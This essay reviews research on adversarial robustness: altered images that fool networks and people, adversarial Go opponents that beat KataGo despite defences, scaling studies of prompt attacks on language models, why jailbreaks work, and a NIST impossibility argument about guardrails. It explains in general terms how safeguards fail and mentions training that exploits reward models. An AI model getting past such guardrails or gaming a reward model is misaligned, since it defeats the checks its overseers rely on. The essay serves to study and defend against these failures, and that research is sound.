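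Christiano guessed that the problem was mostly network size. A network that classifies every slightly altered photograph correctly has to be larger than one that gets most of them right, and a larger network needs more data. He thought adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data, and asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

### What each view predicts

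If Christiano is right, robust accuracy should keep rising as developers train larger networks on more data, and more of the altered images that still fool the best networks should also fool people. If Yudkowsky is right, each round of training removes the known errors, and a new search then finds others that no person would make. This could continue even after a system's average performance is far above human level.

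Christiano's claim was about altered photographs, while Yudkowsky's was about any input that a powerful intelligence could find. A network could withstand every small change to a photograph, as Christiano expected, and still fail on stranger inputs.

Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone would have a competitive training method without such errors by the time people were trying to build general AI with machine learning. Several companies now say they are trying to build it, and the best robust classifier on RobustBench still isn't competitive, since it often fails under attack and is less accurate than ordinary networks on clean images. Yudkowsky has been right about the timing so far, but that doesn't settle whether enough capacity and data would eventually work.

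### Larger image classifiers

Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained that classifier, measured in 2024 how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 depends on network size, the amount of training data and the quality of synthetic images. Their best network reached about 74%, about 3 points above the previous record. They fitted curves to their results and predicted that robust accuracy would rise slowly and level off at around 90%. Getting much beyond 74% by scaling alone would take an impractical amount of computation.

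They also showed people some of the altered images that had fooled their best network. From this small trial, they estimated that people's accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some of the altered images no longer matched their labels. If so, only the gap between 74% and 90% would be due to the network, since the last 10 points would come from flaws in the test.

This study partly supports both sides. More capacity and data do help, and the predicted limit is close to human performance, which fits Christiano's view. But Yudkowsky's claim was about feasible amounts of computing power, and the curves suggest that getting close to human performance by scaling current methods would take more than that. The curves are extrapolated from current methods, so a better training method could change them.

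Larger networks also rely more on shape. When a picture combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, like the cat with elephant skin, people go by shape 96% of the time. ViT-22B, a vision model with 22 billion parameters, went by shape 87% of the time, which was a record. It isn't clear how much of this came from size, since researchers were also trying to make networks rely on shape as people do. A preference for shape doesn't make a network robust to attack, though it may make its remaining errors look less strange. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli found that even the most robust CIFAR-10 networks were confident about a far wider range of images than photographs cover.

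### Changes that people see too

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) tested whether changes that fool a robust network also fool people. The study used four versions of ResNet-50, one trained in the ordinary way and three trained adversarially against changes of total length up to 1, 3 or 10. Each network guided a search for changes to photographs of nine kinds of animal. Some searches aimed only to move the network away from the correct answer, and others to move it toward a particular wrong animal. Online workers then saw each altered photograph for a fifth of a second and chose one of the nine animals.

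The largest changes had a length of 30. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a photograph, shifts each number by about 20 brightness steps. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Random noise of length 30 doesn't alter people's answers, and changes of that size made for the ordinary network had almost no effect on people either.

When photographs were altered by changes of length 30 made for the network trained at length 3, about 90% of people's answers were no longer the original animal. When the changes were aimed at a particular animal, people named it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% expected from guessing. Mixing in part of a real photograph of the target animal, within the same limit, had no effect. The targeted changes worked nearly as well on photographs from the internet and social media, where people named the target 55% of the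 time.

In a 2024 forum essay, Zack M. Davis took this as a sign that Christiano may be right. An attack on a robust network has to find the smallest change that alters the network's answer. If that change also alters what people see, the network must be using many of the features people use. Davis concluded that adversarial examples may mostly come from non-robust features and high-dimensional geometry, which better or more compute-intensive training could address. He called the result a clue and thought it might still be too early to decide between the two views.

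The network matches people only partially. Gaziv and colleagues found that people were typically disrupted only by changes about twice as large as those that disrupted a second network trained in the same way. Between those two sizes, the network is often wrong while people are still right, so it still has adversarial examples in the narrow sense. Training against larger changes didn't close the gap. The network trained against changes of length 10 was no better aligned with people overall, and changes of a given size made with it affected people less.

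### Known attacks and reliable labels

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, replied to Davis that adversarial training may only treat symptoms. He also questioned whether it could be applied to Davis's concern, a system that searches for outcomes that look good. Adversarial training requires a description of what the attacker may do and a correct label for every input the attacker produces.

For photographs, the perturbation budget supplies both, because developers assume that every image within it keeps its original label. A large budget can make this assumption false. If developers trained a network against changes of length 30 and kept the original labels, they would teach it to answer "dog" for pictures in which most people see another animal.

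The perturbation budget has no obvious equivalent for a system that searches for good outcomes. The system's own search takes the attacker's place, and it may cover anything the system could do in the world. Developers also can't assume that similar plans are equally good, since two treatment plans may differ by one digit in a dose. People could judge each plan, but this would be slow and expensive because current training methods need a great many examples.

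Dai's deeper worry is that people's judgements may also have adversarial examples, and he cites the altered animal photographs as evidence that people aren't perfectly robust. In an earlier discussion, he suggested that people's values may make sense only in a small range of situations. Another researcher replied that people can reason about what they know, which should help them notice when a quick judgement is wrong. Dai answered that intuition and reasoning can err in the same direction, and gave cults and conspiracy theories as examples.

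The photographs are weak evidence for this larger claim. In follow-up tests, people saw them for at most 0.8 seconds, and misreading a picture of a frog is very different from reaching a mistaken value after careful thought. But Dai's point about labels doesn't depend on the experiment. Searches have already exploited reward models by going beyond the outputs that people had judged. Christiano's prediction about photographs could therefore come true even if the alignment problem that Davis had in mind remained unsolved.

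### Superhuman Go programs

The board game Go avoids both of Dai's difficulties, because its rules determine which moves are legal and who has won. Programs also play Go far better than people do. If skill made programs robust, Go would be one of the most likely places to see it.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes opponents trained against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it chooses moves by combining a neural network's output with a search through possible continuations. The opponents played only legal moves. During training, they could query KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

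The first opponent exploited a weakness in how KataGo decided when to end a game. It trained with 0.13% of KataGo's training computation and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers fixed the weakness with a simple rule and trained a new opponent against the repaired program. The new opponent used less than 14% of KataGo's training computation and won more than 97% of games against a version with enough search to be superhuman. It still won 72% of games when KataGo used 10 million search steps per move.

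Wang and colleagues' opponents were so bad at Go that they lost even to amateurs. The second one beat KataGo because KataGo misjudges the safety of some large, ring-shaped groups of stones. Other leading Go programs had the same weakness, and human experts learned to exploit it without a computer's help.

These games combine the two kinds of failure. A search selected the positions, as in an adversarial attack, but they were also unlike most of the positions in KataGo's games against itself. In self-play, a program's opponent has the same weaknesses, so the program may never learn to correct them.

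### Attempts to repair them

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first came from KataGo's developer, who had already added examples of the ring-shaped groups to the program's training. For the second, the researchers alternated between training an opponent and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer instead of the usual convolutional network, in case the weakness came from that type of network.

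All three defences worked well against the original opponent, but none withstood a new one. The table gives the opponents' win rates. The new opponents played against programs that used 65,536 search steps per move.

| Defence | Original opponent | Newly trained opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Training on chosen positions | 0% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent at most | 42% |
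| Vision transformer | 2.5%, with 512 search steps | 78% |

Most of the successful new opponents again exploited ring-shaped groups, with differences in size, position or the stones inside. People barely notice these differences and find every version about equally easy to defend against. The programs had trained on many examples but hadn't learned the general idea, which an amateur picks up quickly. One opponent found an unrelated weakness and won 91% of games against a December 2023 version of KataGo that used 512 search steps per move.

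More search helped against some opponents, but not all. After the nine rounds, a new opponent trained with less than 5% of the defended program's computation won 81% of games when that program used 512 steps per move, but only 4% when it used 4,096. The opponents in the table still won often at 65,536 steps.

The results suggest that skill alone will not remove such errors, much as Yudkowsky predicted. They are weaker evidence against Christiano's view, because he said that adversarial training would need enough capacity and data. KataGo's developer at first started only 0.08% of its self-play games from the chosen positions, and later a few tenths of a per cent. In the nine-round defence, 18% of the games were against the latest opponent, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them, which limited how many attacks the program was trained against.

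Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might still protect a Go program, since defending against any fixed attack took little compute. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting the program keep learning while someone attacks it. An attacker who can practise against a frozen copy has a large advantage, because the program can't learn from its defeats.

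### Language models, size and reasoning time

Size alone hasn't reliably made language models robust. In 2024, Nikolaus Howe and colleagues, mostly from FAR AI, compared models ranging from millions to billions of parameters. Without safety training, the larger models weren't consistently harder to attack. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples to improve, although each example took more computation. Attackers' success rates rose smoothly as they used more computation.

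At every model size in the study, attackers gained more from additional computation than defenders did. The trends suggested that defenders might gain the advantage with much larger models, which is a version of Christiano's prediction, but this conclusion depends on extending the trends well beyond the data.

Giving a model more time to reason is another way to use computation. Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that attacks on two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, generally succeeded less often as the models reasoned for longer. In many cases, the success rate approached zero, even without adversarial training for those tasks. The main exceptions were requests that were ambiguous under the model's rules. Dai's point about labels applies here too, because more reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule but can't supply a correct answer that the developers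 never settled.

These studies used models that developers have since replaced, so their exact success rates are a poor guide to current systems. But the problem has persisted. A later paper by Apostol Vassilev, who leads work on NIST's taxonomy of attacks, cites a large public competition in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

### Why crafted prompts still work

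Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, but a carefully written prompt can sometimes get a model to comply. In 2023, Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt gave two general reasons why this happens.

One reason more capable models can still fail is that their training has several aims that can conflict. Developers first train a model to continue text plausibly, then to follow instructions, and also to refuse harmful requests. In most conversations, these aims all lead to the same answer, but a prompt can create a situation in which continuing plausibly or following instructions leads to one answer and safety requires another. The model's answer then depends on how strongly training reinforced each aim in similar situations, and safety training may never have included any.

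The other reason is that safety training covers much less than the model can do. A model learns from an enormous range of text, but its examples of refusal come from a far smaller set. It may therefore be able to understand and fulfil a request written in a form it never learned to refuse. In that case, refusal fails because the request is outside the distribution of the safety training.

Greater ability can widen this gap unless safety training expands with it, because a model that understands more kinds of input can also understand forbidden requests in more forms. Greater ability could also help close the gap if it makes the model better at recognising what a request is for. These opposing effects may be part of the reason studies of model size have given mixed results.

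### What the NIST proof establishes

In June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every adversarial prompt. Guardrails here are any rules or filters that block what an organisation's policy forbids. The proof comes from *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), which a security journal published in May 2026. In the paper, "alignment" means only that a system processes acceptable prompts and blocks forbidden ones.

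Vassilev adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Take a large number *n*, such as a million, and consider this statement about a forbidden prompt *x*:

"Every program that prints *x* is longer than *n* bits."

Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, since adding harmless text to one produces another. The statement is therefore true of all but finitely many forbidden prompts.

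Suppose a checker could prove the statement for some prompt. A program could then go through all the prompts and possible proofs in order and print the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. The program would need only a fixed set of instructions plus the number *n*, which takes about 20 bits to write if *n* is a million. If *n* is large enough, the whole program is shorter than *n* bits, so it would print a prompt that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. The checker can therefore never prove the statement, even though it is true of infinitely many prompts.

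This establishes a limit on what a fixed checker can prove about a prompt's complexity, but a filter can block a prompt without knowing how complex it is. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but that doesn't follow from the argument. A filter that blocks every prompt is a counterexample, because no adversarial prompt can evade it, even though such a filter is useless.

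The paper also gives a version of its proof for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a certain length. This version has two cases, and in one of them the statement about complexity is false, so a checker that fails to prove it hasn't missed a true statement.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes a trade-off between safety and usefulness in guardrails that decide which programs an AI agent may run. When "dangerous" depends on what a program does, no guardrail can block every dangerous program and also allow every harmless one. It would have to decide correctly, for every possible program, whether it behaves in a certain way, which no algorithm can do. A finite blacklist also fails, because there are infinitely many dangerous programs.

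A guardrail can still block every dangerous program under this result if it also blocks some harmless ones. For instance, a developer could let an agent run only a short list of approved programs. Impossibility proofs of this kind don't establish how much less useful this would make the agent, how often a guardrail will fail, or how hard the failures are to find.

NIST's practical advice is sensible whether or not the proof supports it. NIST recommends searching constantly for new adversarial prompts, updating the guardrails when one is found, and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds. The goal is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. The Go experiments suggest this may be difficult. After nine rounds of defence, training a new opponent to beat the program at low levels of search took less computation than training the original opponent to beat the undefended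 program. At high levels of search, the defended program was harder to beat.

### Errors, goals and adversaries

A model that complies with a crafted prompt has a gap in its refusals, but this is weak evidence that it has a harmful goal of its own, because the user chose the outcome and searched for a way to get it. KataGo's defeats are also capability failures, since its moves still look like attempts to win, based on a misjudgment of the position. A model with a wrong goal would keep bringing about the same unwanted outcome without anyone steering it there.

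Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, uses this distinction to argue against treating alignment as a branch of computer security. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), he points out that a defence which blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt. A training method that produces good values 99% of the time doesn't decay in this way, because gradient descent doesn't adapt to defeat it. After release, the adversaries are the users. He notes that ChatGPT doesn't steer ordinary conversations towards situations in which it would break its own rules.

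Pope also argues that good values can't require perfect robustness, because people don't have it. Torture, hunger or exhaustion could make anyone act badly, and most people try to avoid them. He thinks a system should likewise steer away from inputs that would corrupt its values, and that this is much easier than being immune to every attack. He accepts that a misaligned system could itself become an adversary, and concludes that the aim should be to avoid creating one.

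One reply to *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* is that the choice of loss function and training data largely determines whether the resulting system is adversarial. Yudkowsky had made a related point in 2018, arguing that developers can't assume an optimiser is neutral if it is powerful enough to reproduce humanlike thought from labelled examples.

Pope is right that gradient descent doesn't plot against developers, and his argument is a good reason not to treat every successful prompt attack as a sign of hidden hostility. But a search can exploit errors without being hostile, as happens when training overoptimises a reward model. A method that works 99% of the time on ordinary outputs may therefore do much worse on the outputs that training selects.

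His proposal also requires a system to recognise what it should avoid. His evidence is that chatbots say they would rather not be manipulated, which shows little about whether they would notice manipulation as it happened. KataGo was trained to avoid losing, but it still entered losing positions because it evaluated them as safe.
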